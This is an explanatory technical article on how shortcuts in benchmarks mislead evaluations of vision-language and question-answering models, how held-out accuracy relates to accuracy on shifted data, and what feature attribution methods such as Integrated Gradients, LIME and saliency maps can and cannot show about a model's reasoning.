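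The no-image control shows why an exact answer is more informative than a simple one. Without images, the three models answered 3 to every question about the number of visible floors and were right 43% of the time. On another task, always answering 0 was right 51% of the time. The researchers also made a multiple-choice version of a question about the total number of blocks and deliberately put the right answer third every time. Gemma4-31B scored 100% on this version without seeing any objects.

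Asking about the same property in two ways exposed another weakness, which a test of counting alone would have missed. After training on 800 similar objects, Qwen3.5-27B got all the colour counts right for 68.6% of the test objects, up from 3.0%. The counts are enough to work out which colours are most common, but when asked for the most common colours, the trained model answered correctly only 35.0% of the time from the images, compared with 74.2% when it received its own counts as text.

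### Shortcuts in the tests themselves

A diagnostic test can contain shortcuts too, sometimes because of how its makers tried to remove an earlier one. In 2020, Damien Teney and colleagues showed that several methods with high VQA-CP scores exploited the way the dataset was built. Suppose 90% of the bananas in the training set are yellow and 90% of those in the test set are green. A developer who knows about the reversal can train the model to avoid common training answers. The model could then score 90% on the test by always answering "green", without using the image. It would score only 10% on ordinary held-out photographs of bananas, so testing it on both sets would reveal this.

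When a test pairs one image with a true and a false caption, a model can often reject the false one without seeing the image, because captions like "The grass is eating the horse" are implausible for almost any photograph. SugarCrepe (2023) found that text-only models could beat vision-language models on several earlier tests, including ARO, by choosing the more plausible or grammatical caption. SugarCrepe's own test uses more natural false captions written by a language model, with examples selected so that plausibility and grammar no longer favour the true caption. Winoground uses two images and two captions, each caption right for one image, so preferring the more plausible caption does not help.

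He and Chen looked for similar shortcuts in three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. They trained small classifiers to tell the two kinds apart, using the internal activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B when it received only the text or only the image. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random unanswerable example higher than a random answerable one, which is 50% for guessing.

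In one part of the MM-UPD benchmark, the text alone was enough to separate answerable from unanswerable questions perfectly (AUROC 100%), evidently because removing answer options to create the unanswerable ones left a recognisable trace. In the part of TUBench that uses tables, the text was no better than chance (50%), but the images alone gave an AUROC of 100% because the unanswerable questions were created by blanking out table cells. A text-only check would have missed this leakage. A third benchmark, UNK-VQA, had little leakage overall from either the text or the images alone.

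To build a cleaner set, He and Chen generated 30,386 questions about unedited photographs and removed those that were easiest for a text-only classifier. After an AI model checked the unanswerable questions against the images, 926 remained, and He and Chen added the same number of answerable ones. On the 300 test questions, new classifiers using only the text or only the image did no better than guessing. But each classifier had only about 240 training examples and used activations from the same model as the filter, so a different model with more examples might still find a pattern.

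### Checking a diagnostic test

These failures suggest several checks for anyone building or choosing a diagnostic test:

- Train one model on the text alone and another on the images alone, using part of the test, and score them on the rest. An untrained model may miss patterns, as it did on VSI-Bench.
- Work out the best score possible from repeating one answer or always choosing the same option position.
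- Score the unaltered examples too. If a model fails on those, its failure on the altered ones says little about shortcuts.
- Add a control that makes the same change without the suspected cause of the failure, such as the surroundings in an illusion or the false content of an inserted sentence.
- Have people answer both versions, and report individual accuracy as well as majority votes.
- If a method was designed for the diagnostic test, run the same trained model on ordinary held-out data.

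*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) checks benchmarks with little new work, using the answers to individual questions that ordinary evaluations already record and one additional text-only run per model. It looks for questions that don't need the image, wrong answer keys, and option positions that help models choose the right answer. Its case study is MMStar, whose makers had already removed the questions that text-only models could answer.

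## When is held-out accuracy still a good guide?

Held-out accuracy is still useful, even though diagnostic tests expose faults that it misses. People draw three conclusions from a high score: that the model is better than lower-scoring ones, that it will do about as well on other data, and that it answers for the right reasons. The first is well supported, at least when the models differ clearly and the new data are ordinary examples of the same task. But the score is a poor guide to how well the model will do on other data, and very little can be learned from it alone about how the model reaches its answers.

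### New questions for SQuAD models

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) checked whether scores on SQuAD, which had been in heavy use for almost four years, held up on new questions. They collected four test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each, using nearly the same procedure as the original. One set used new Wikipedia passages, and the others used New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They ran more than 100 SQuAD leaderboard models on these sets without retraining. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 others.

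| Source of the passages | Models' average drop in F1 | People's drop in F1 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 0.89 |

R² is the share of the variation in the models' new scores that a straight line through their original scores accounts for.

The Wikipedia result suggests that years of reusing the test set had done little harm. The later, higher-scoring models lost no more on new questions than the early ones did. They should have lost more if developers had been fitting their models to the test set's quirks, as the Kaggle competitor did.

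The ranking also changed little on the other sources. BERT-Large came eighth on both SQuAD and Amazon, and a version of BiDAF went from 93rd to 95th. The main exception was XLNet, which topped the leaderboard but fell to fifth on Amazon. It also lost nearly 10 points on the New York Times, where BERT lost about 2, so it was a poor choice for answering questions about news.

The level of performance was much less predictable. BERT-Large scored 92.7 on SQuAD and 80.8 on Amazon reviews, a drop that its SQuAD score gave no indication of. The reviews were not much harder for people, whose scores fell about as much on new Wikipedia passages as on the reviews. Miller, Krauth and colleagues also compared the answer types, sentence structure and required reasoning in each dataset, but differences in these explained little of the models' drop.

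### How researchers fit the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in image models. They compared accuracy on familiar data, which come from the same distribution as the training set, with accuracy on shifted data, which come from a different one. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train many models on the familiar data, varying their design, size, training time and number of training examples.
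2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out familiar examples and on shifted ones.
3. Convert both accuracies with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, and fit a straight line to the results.

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its inverse turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a trend in the raw percentages usually bends near the top, and applying the inverse straightens it.

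The Amazon scores show how well this can work. BERT-Large's scores of 92.7 and 80.8 become 1.45 and 0.87, and BiDAF's scores of 77.2 and 56.2 become 0.75 and 0.16. The line through these two points is

Φ⁻¹(Amazon) ≈ 1.01 × Φ⁻¹(SQuAD) − 0.60.

A model called Jenga scored 82.8 on SQuAD, so the line predicts about 64 on Amazon, and its actual score there was 64.1. For XLNet-123, a variant of XLNet, the line predicts about 85, and the score was 85.7. For XLNet itself, the line predicts about 86, but the score was only 81.7. The −0.60 can't be calculated from SQuAD alone, so predicting a model's score on new data requires first testing a few other models on those data.

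Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They fitted a line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy on new data. R² was 0.995 across 1,060 models on a new version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 0.984 on satellite images from later years. Training longer or on more examples moved a model along this line.

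They also give a simple mathematical model that produces such a line. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the input be yμ plus Gaussian noise of size σ in d dimensions. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). Now suppose that in the shifted data μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a direction of length 1, and σ becomes γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + (β/γσ)(θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

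The first term on the right is a straight line. The second depends on how much the shift overlaps with what the classifier learned. If Δ is random and d is large, the overlap is close to zero (around 1/√d), so all the classifiers fall near one line. If someone who knows the classifiers chooses Δ, the overlap can be large and differ between classifiers, and then they no longer fall near one line.

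Tests aimed at a shortcut are more like the second case. For example, McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT were otherwise similar but scored differently on sentence swaps.

The linear trend can also fail when nobody has designed the test to target the models. Miller, Taori and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on those from the new one.

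### Do improvements carry over to other benchmarks?

Researchers often use a benchmark to compare methods rather than finished models. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained 20 methods published between 2016 and 2020 separately on each of 32 question-answering benchmarks. They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of method pairs ranked in the same order on two benchmarks minus the share ranked in opposite orders.

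Between SQuAD and five other benchmarks with human-written questions, τ ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. The lowest value was for DROP, which tests arithmetic as well as reading. A τ of 0.77 means that the two benchmarks rank about 88% of pairs of methods in the same order. A method that does better on SQuAD is therefore likely to do better on other reading tests if it is trained on them. But a model trained only on SQuAD usually doesn't do well on those tests.

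Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark whose passages were random words. To make each question, they took a few neighbouring words from the passage, removed one and scrambled the rest. The model had to find the missing word in the passage. Although the passages had no meaning, this benchmark ranked older methods, which were not pretrained on large amounts of text, much as SQuAD did. Both benchmarks apparently rewarded matching similar words, so agreement between two rankings does not prove that either test measures comprehension. The nonsense benchmark did not rank pretrained methods as SQuAD did, so pretraining must have improved something other than this kind of matching.

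For finished models too, accuracy on shifted data often rises roughly linearly with accuracy on familiar data. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, evaluated more than 350 models on 16 datasets and found that, in many cases, accuracy on familiar data alone determined accuracy on shifted data. Models that had no training on the task, or saw only a few examples in the prompt, were more robust to shifted data than fully fine-tuned models.

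Rankings of more recent language models can be just as stable. In the rewording experiment by Lunardi and colleagues, τ between the old and new rankings was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. But their models' average accuracy ranged from 24%, about the same as guessing, to 87%, and models that far apart are easy to rank. Choosing between two close competitors is harder. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that a benchmark of mostly easy questions can show a near tie between models that harder questions would clearly separate. It found such mismatches in difficulty to be common among the 25 popular benchmarks it examined.

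Training may also prepare some models better than others for a particular kind of task. According to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), the rankings of language models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, differed, but became much more similar once every model had received the same preparation for each task.

### When better models do worse

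A strong overall correlation can hide large groups of examples for which it is reversed. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each one got right. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a group of examples on which models with higher familiar accuracy do worse. They then measured the correlation on models not used in the search.

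Across all 71,433 chest X-rays from a new hospital system, models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on familiar data. For a group of 55,000 of those images, the correlation was −0.60. The correlation was also negative for about half of a set of online comments that models had to classify as toxic or not, but for only 6% of PACS, a set of drawings and photographs. Random groups of images or comments kept the positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal.

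The search used the same examples as the final measurement, so the effect might be weaker on new X-rays of the same kind. The group would also be hard to find by sorting the images. The clearest medical difference was a label for less common conditions of the lining of the lungs, which 68% of the selected X-rays had, compared with 61% of the full set.

The choice of datasets may explain why held-out accuracy so often correlates linearly with accuracy on shifted test sets. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many shifted test sets preserve shortcuts that work on the held-out set, so a model that relies on them does well on both. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative.

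Results for vision-language models are mixed. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested some on their selected groups without further training, and the correlations stayed between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn that this is not evidence of robustness, because the models' training data are unknown and may have included all of these public images or none of them.

*OODBench* (2026) found that shifted images lowered the scores of nine vision-language models by fairly similar amounts, which would leave their ranking mostly intact. The drops varied much more between models on images that were simply hard.

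*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on questions on which common shortcuts fail. Covering more kinds of shortcut in training improved the models' accuracy on new questions of this type but lowered it on ordinary ones. A developer choosing by accuracy on ordinary questions would have picked the versions that relied more on shortcuts.

Good accuracy on one shifted test set doesn't guarantee good accuracy on another either. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with up to 32 billion parameters on 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI, and tested them on seven other datasets about the relation between two sentences. After training on SNLI, OPT-30B scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MNLI, but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

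They also checked whether a model that did unusually well on one shifted test set did unusually well on the others. At several points during training, they predicted the model's score on each shifted set from its score on the familiar one, then measured how the prediction errors correlated between shifted sets. They found no consistent pattern. Errors on the same two sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. The models are small by current standards and the datasets all test one task, so the result may not hold more widely.

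### Can harder tests repair a faulty benchmark?

One popular way to make benchmarks harder is adversarial filtering, which keeps only the examples that an existing model gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that this guarantees low scores without fixing the underlying problems. They say a benchmark should require the ability it is meant to test, have correct and unambiguous labels, be able to detect small but real improvements, and not reward harmful social biases.

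Their main objection is that a model can do well on a filtered test because its mistakes differ from those of the model used for filtering, not because it is better. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. On a test built from the first model's mistakes, the first scores 0% and the second 90%, although neither is better. Filtering can also remove every question about a skill the first model has mastered, so a later model could lack that skill without losing any points.

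Filtering can also concentrate labelling errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 examples have the wrong label, and a model gives the true answer to all 20 and to 90% of the other 980. The filter keeps the model's 98 real mistakes and the 20 mislabelled examples, so the share of wrong labels rises from 2% to 17%.

ReCoRD, one of the benchmarks Liu and colleagues compared, may show how filtering questions affects rankings. It excludes questions that a strong model of the time answered correctly. Its ranking agreed with SQuAD's for methods better than that model, but not for weaker ones.

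Bowman and Dahl support some unusual tests, including contrast sets, diagnostic sets for specific failures, and contests that compare how hard it is to fool different systems.

The best reply is that a shifted test can be built without reference to any model's answers, which is how Miller, Krauth and colleagues chose their news articles, posts and reviews. People lost at most 3 points on these tests, while models lost an average of 14 on Reddit and 17 on Amazon, so neither filtering nor bad questions can explain most of those drops. Bowman and Dahl's standard concerns performance within one domain, so a benchmark of Wikipedia questions could meet it and still not show how a model would do on product reviews.

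Their standard also depends on diagnostic tests, because it requires a benchmark to have no patterns that would let a model score well without the intended ability. Researchers have found many of those patterns by removing or changing parts of the input.

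## How do attributions work, and what can they prove?

Anyone who tests a model by changing its input has to decide what to change. A 20-word question contains 190 pairs of words, and a photograph contains thousands of patches, so trying every change soon takes a lot of computation. Attributions score how much each part of the input contributes to the output, which suggests where to start.

Attribution methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review containing the word "eastwood". Of four common methods applied to the same model, one gave that word the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. The methods disagree partly because they define "contribution" differently.

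### Credit relative to a reference input

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to a network's output F(x), relative to a reference input x′. The network computes F(x), a single number such as the probability of one answer, from the input x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The reference x′ is an input that carries no information, such as a black image or a question with zeros in place of its words. The definition needs a reference because crediting a cause involves comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

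One simple candidate is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂F/∂xᵢ. Each measures how fast the output changes when xᵢ changes very slightly. In a linear model, these are just the model's weights. But the gradient fails when the output has levelled off. Take

F(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂),

and think of x₁ and x₂ as two clues, either of which is enough to make the model certain. With neither clue, F(0, 0) = 0. With both, F(1, 1) = 1. At (1, 1), a slight change to either clue leaves the output at 1, so both partial derivatives are zero. The gradient therefore gives neither clue any credit, although together they raised the output from 0 to 1.

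### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this problem by adding up gradients all the way from the reference input to the real one. It follows the straight line x′ + α(x − x′), where α goes from 0 to 1. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

In the example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α), where the two clues add up to 2α. Until α reaches 0.5, the output rises with either clue, and both partial derivatives are 1. After that, both are 0. Each clue's attribution is therefore

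(1 − 0) × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.5,

and the two attributions add up to 1, the whole rise in the output.

For a real network, software replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m.

With m = 5, the example's points are at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The derivative is 1 at only the first two, so each clue gets 2/5 = 0.4, and the total falls short by 0.2. With 101 points, each clue gets 50/101, or about 0.495. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value. They advise developers to check the total every time and add points if it is off. For text, each word enters the network as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of those numbers.

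Integrated Gradients has four properties that seem desirable in any division of credit:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- No credit without influence: if F does not depend on a variable, that variable's attribution is zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two variables never changes F, and they have equal values in both the real and the reference input, they get equal attributions.

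Completeness follows from the chain rule. Along the line, the output changes at the rate dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that F(x) − F(x′) equals the sum of the attributions. This requires F to be smooth enough along the line. For min(x₁, x₂), for instance, the partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) states the smoothness condition more strictly than the original paper.

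Other paths also satisfy completeness. A path that raises x₁ to 1 before changing x₂ would give all the credit to x₁. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats symmetric variables equally. But a method that averages over several paths can also have all four properties, so the properties do not identify one correct answer.

### How the reference input changes the answer

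The attributions for min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) depend on where the line starts:

| Reference input | Rise in output | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting from (0.5, 0), the output levels off a third of the way along the line. By then x₁ has risen by 1/6 and x₂ by 1/3, and these increases are their attributions. Starting from (1, 0), the output is already 1, so both attributions are zero.

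The choice of reference matters just as much for real inputs. The usual reference for a photograph is a black image, so a black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets zero attribution even if the network relies on it, for example to recognise an animal's dark nose. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings. These match no real sentence, but training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a reasonable stand-in for "no information".

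### Other ways to divide the credit

Occlusion covers or deletes one part of the input at a time and measures how much the output changes. In the example with two clues, deleting either one leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both a score of zero, just as the gradient does.

LIME runs the model on many copies of the input with random parts missing. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

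Shapley values come from game theory. To compute them, one starts from the reference input, switches the features to their real values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order of switching. Because n features have n! orders, tools such as SHAP approximate this average.

Relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network layer by layer until it reaches the input, dividing it at each step among the units that contributed. The result depends on the network's internal structure, so two networks that give the same output for every input can have different attributions.

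Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values are black-box methods, which need only a model's inputs and outputs. Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation are white-box methods, which also need access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use them on a model they can reach only through a company's website.

Even methods with good theoretical properties can disagree. For min(x₁, x₂), with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller variable all along the straight line from the reference to the input. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, because the output can't rise until both variables have. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

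### When the output is a long text

All of these methods explain a single number, but a language model that writes a paragraph produces a new probability distribution for every token. Each token it writes then becomes part of the input for the next. If x is the prompt and y₁, …, y_T are the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is

p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

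Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that an investigator must therefore specify what the scores are meant to explain. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The model's own words "Le chien est" deserve some of the credit for making "noir" likely to come next. To find out which English word led to "noir", however, the investigator should hold the French words fixed and divide the credit among the words of the prompt. To explain the whole translation, the investigator should attribute the logarithm of the product above.

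Nguyen tested Integrated Gradients on answers that OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open language model, gave to 120 factual questions. When every earlier token could receive credit, the model's own words got 29% of the credit by absolute value, and the user's question got 25%. The rest went to the system prompt and formatting tokens. When only the prompt could receive credit, almost half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens changed. Someone tracing a false statement in a summary could easily see high scores on the model's earlier words and wrongly conclude that the source document played no part.

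Completeness also failed in this model, a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks can switch abruptly along the line from the reference input, and the gradients don't capture the resulting jumps in the output. With 200 points, the attributions typically missed the true change in output by 47%, or by 17% when Nguyen kept the choice of subnetworks fixed. The ranking was still useful, because removing tokens in order of attribution affected the score more than removing them in random order for 91% of the output tokens tested.

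### One attribution, opposite behaviours

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that two common inferences from attributions are unsafe for any method that is complete and linear, which includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. One is that increasing a feature with a positive attribution would increase the output. The other is that a feature with a zero attribution makes no difference to the output.

The problem appears even with a single feature t. Suppose its actual value is 1, its reference value is 0, and a user wants to know how the output changes as t varies between 0.8 and 1.2.

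| Model | Output at t = 0.8 | At t = 1 | At t = 1.2 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: t | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| B: 1.5t up to 0.8, then 2 − t | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C: 1.25t up to 0.8, then 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D: 1 − 0.25t up to 0.8, then t | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |

When there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal F(1) − F(0), regardless of F's values between those points. Models A, B and C all have an attribution of 1, although a small increase in t raises A's output, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. Models A and D behave identically in the range that interests the user, but their attributions differ.

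The theorem extends this to models with many features, under two assumptions. First, the reference input must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. If the method averages over several reference inputs, at least some of them must lie outside that range. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviours in question with straight-line pieces outside the range, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

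To prove this, Bilodeau and colleagues build models that are sums of one-feature functions fⱼ. Linearity lets them treat each feature separately, and completeness then fixes its attribution at fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ) when there is one reference input, x′. They can give fⱼ any behaviour near xⱼ, then adjust its slope farther away until the attribution takes any value they choose. So for any two behaviours a user wants to tell apart, they can build one model with each behaviour and give both the same attribution.

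Suppose the user's rule is to answer "rising" with probability q when they see that attribution. The rule is then right with probability q for the rising model and 1 − q for the falling one. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. The theorem defines sensitivity and specificity as the rule's lowest success rates over all models with each of the two behaviours, so their sum can't exceed 1.

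This is a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on trained networks than on models built to make them fail. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method did well on the three image datasets. The image results matter less in practice, because each feature was a single pixel that changed by at most 10% of its range, and few people use a heat map (a picture of an image's attributions) to predict the effect of such a change.

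Users more often want to know how the output would change without a feature. If a model adds up the effects of its features, a complete and linear attribution gives this change exactly, provided that "without" means setting the feature to its reference value. But neural networks combine features in more complicated ways. In the example with two clues, each clue has an attribution of 0.5, yet removing either one alone doesn't change the output.

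Nguyen points out that the theorem does not strictly apply to Integrated Gradients on the mixture-of-experts model, where completeness fails. But this gives little reason to trust the method more, since failing completeness does not make a method more informative.

### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on enough changed inputs to answer it. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by ε or more. The user tries n random values in that range and concludes that the feature matters if any of them changes the output. If the feature has no effect, this test never gives a false positive.

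To calculate how often it misses a real effect, assume that the output can't change more than L times as fast as the feature. An effect that reaches ε must then be above zero for a distance of at least ε/L on each side of its peak. A random value falls in that region with probability of at least 2ε/(Lδ), or half that if the peak is at the edge of the range. The chance of detecting the effect in n tries is therefore at least

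1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each try succeeds with probability 0.4, and five tries detect the effect 92% of the time. But the number of model runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark. A method that narrows down which features to test would therefore be valuable even if it were sometimes wrong.

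### Heat maps that hardly depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps that look convincing because they highlight the object in a photograph depend on the model at all. In one check, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

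Plain gradients changed considerably in both checks, as did Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image using a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when all the weights were random, so it can't be used to find out what a network has learned. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp boundaries in a picture without a trained model.

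In the Integrated Gradients map, the pattern of positive and negative scores lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several more blocks of layers had been randomized. The outline remains because the formula multiplies each gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is the photograph itself when the reference is black. A map from a random network is then a noisy copy of the photograph, and a viewer who sees a bird in it may assume that the network relied on the bird.

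Researchers still use these checks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do produce different maps when the network's weights are randomized, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the random-weights check to support a new method. Passing such a check shows only that a map depends on the network, and the map may still highlight the wrong parts of the input.

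### Tests with planted shortcuts

To test whether a method highlights the right parts of an input, researchers need a model whose predictions they can already explain. Bastings and colleagues created such models by planting shortcuts in three datasets, two of film reviews and one of online comments. They inserted invented tokens into copies of real examples and set the labels by a rule. In the simplest version, one token meant "positive" and another "negative". In a harder version, both tokens appeared and their order determined the label.

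BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of language network, were trained on the original examples plus 20% more with planted tokens. The models then labelled at least 99.7% of new planted examples correctly. Models trained without the planted tokens labelled 50% of them correctly, so the tokens must have determined the answers. The table shows how many of the planted tokens each method put at the top of its ranking for short film reviews. Several methods produce a list of numbers for each token and then reduce it to one score. The first two rows differ only in how they reduce the list.

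| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the list | 99% | 100% | 95% | 51% |
| Gradient, average of the list | 41% | 42% | 28% | 28% |
| Integrated Gradients, zeros as reference | 29% | 31% | 100% | 83% |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder token as reference | 71% | 71% | 100% | 71% |
| LIME | 98% | 77% | 100% | 85% |

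The method that worked best on BERT did poorly on the LSTM's ordered pairs. Technical details that reports often leave out also made a large difference. Changing the reference input more than doubled the success of Integrated Gradients on BERT, though increasing the number of points along the line from 100 to 1,000 barely helped. The successes are consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which rules out a guarantee for all models but allows a method to work well on some.

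Each figure comes from a single trained model, and both kinds of network are old, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to current networks. Developers can still use the same procedure on a current model. Before relying on a method, they can plant a shortcut in a copy of the model and check whether the method finds it. Even a method that passes this test doesn't show what rule the model follows, because a reader who sees both tokens of an ordered pair highlighted still can't tell that their order matters.

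### Predicting answers to changed questions

*Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) tests whether attributions predict how a question-answering model responds to realistic changes. In one example, a RoBERTa model correctly answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the word "documentary" in each film's description, which suggests that the model had compared the two. But the model still answered "yes" when the researchers replaced either or both words with "romance".

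They repeated this with 50 yes/no questions that compare two things, writing four versions of each. For each attribution method, they added up the scores of the words to be changed. If the total was above a threshold, they predicted that the model's answer would change. They also used the scores of names and numbers in 276 SQuAD questions to predict whether Jia and Liang's distracting sentences would mislead the model.

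| Basis for the prediction | Yes/no questions | SQuAD with distracting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the commoner outcome | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| The model's confidence | 64.0% | 58.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.0% | 61.6% |
| LIME | 72.0% | 67.7% |
| Scores for pairs of words | 84.0% | 70.0% |

The last row is Ye and colleagues' own method, which applies Integrated Gradients to the attention weights one layer at a time. The network uses these weights to combine information from different words, so the method scores pairs of words. This makes sense for these questions because the model has to relate words in the question to words in the passage.

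Attributions clearly contained some information about the model's behaviour, but predictions from single-word scores were wrong for more than a quarter of the questions. The figures are somewhat optimistic, since the researchers chose each threshold to give the best result on the same questions. With 50 yes/no questions, each figure has a standard error of about 5 or 6 percentage points. Some influences also don't correspond to particular words. Changing the order of the paragraphs often changed the model's answer, probably because the model had learned where answers tend to appear, and none of the methods could show this.

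### A shortcut that is missing from the picture

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) demonstrated another blind spot. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep, then trained an image network to distinguish sheep from cows. The network learned to rely on the square and often mistook sheep for cows in ordinary test photographs, which had no square.

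Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep when applied to one of these mistakes. The network erred because the red square was missing, and a heat map can highlight only what is in the picture. Someone looking at this map would probably conclude that the error came from how the network processed the sheep. An investigator who already suspected that the missing square mattered could add it to the photograph and see whether the answer changed, but the map gives no reason to suspect this.

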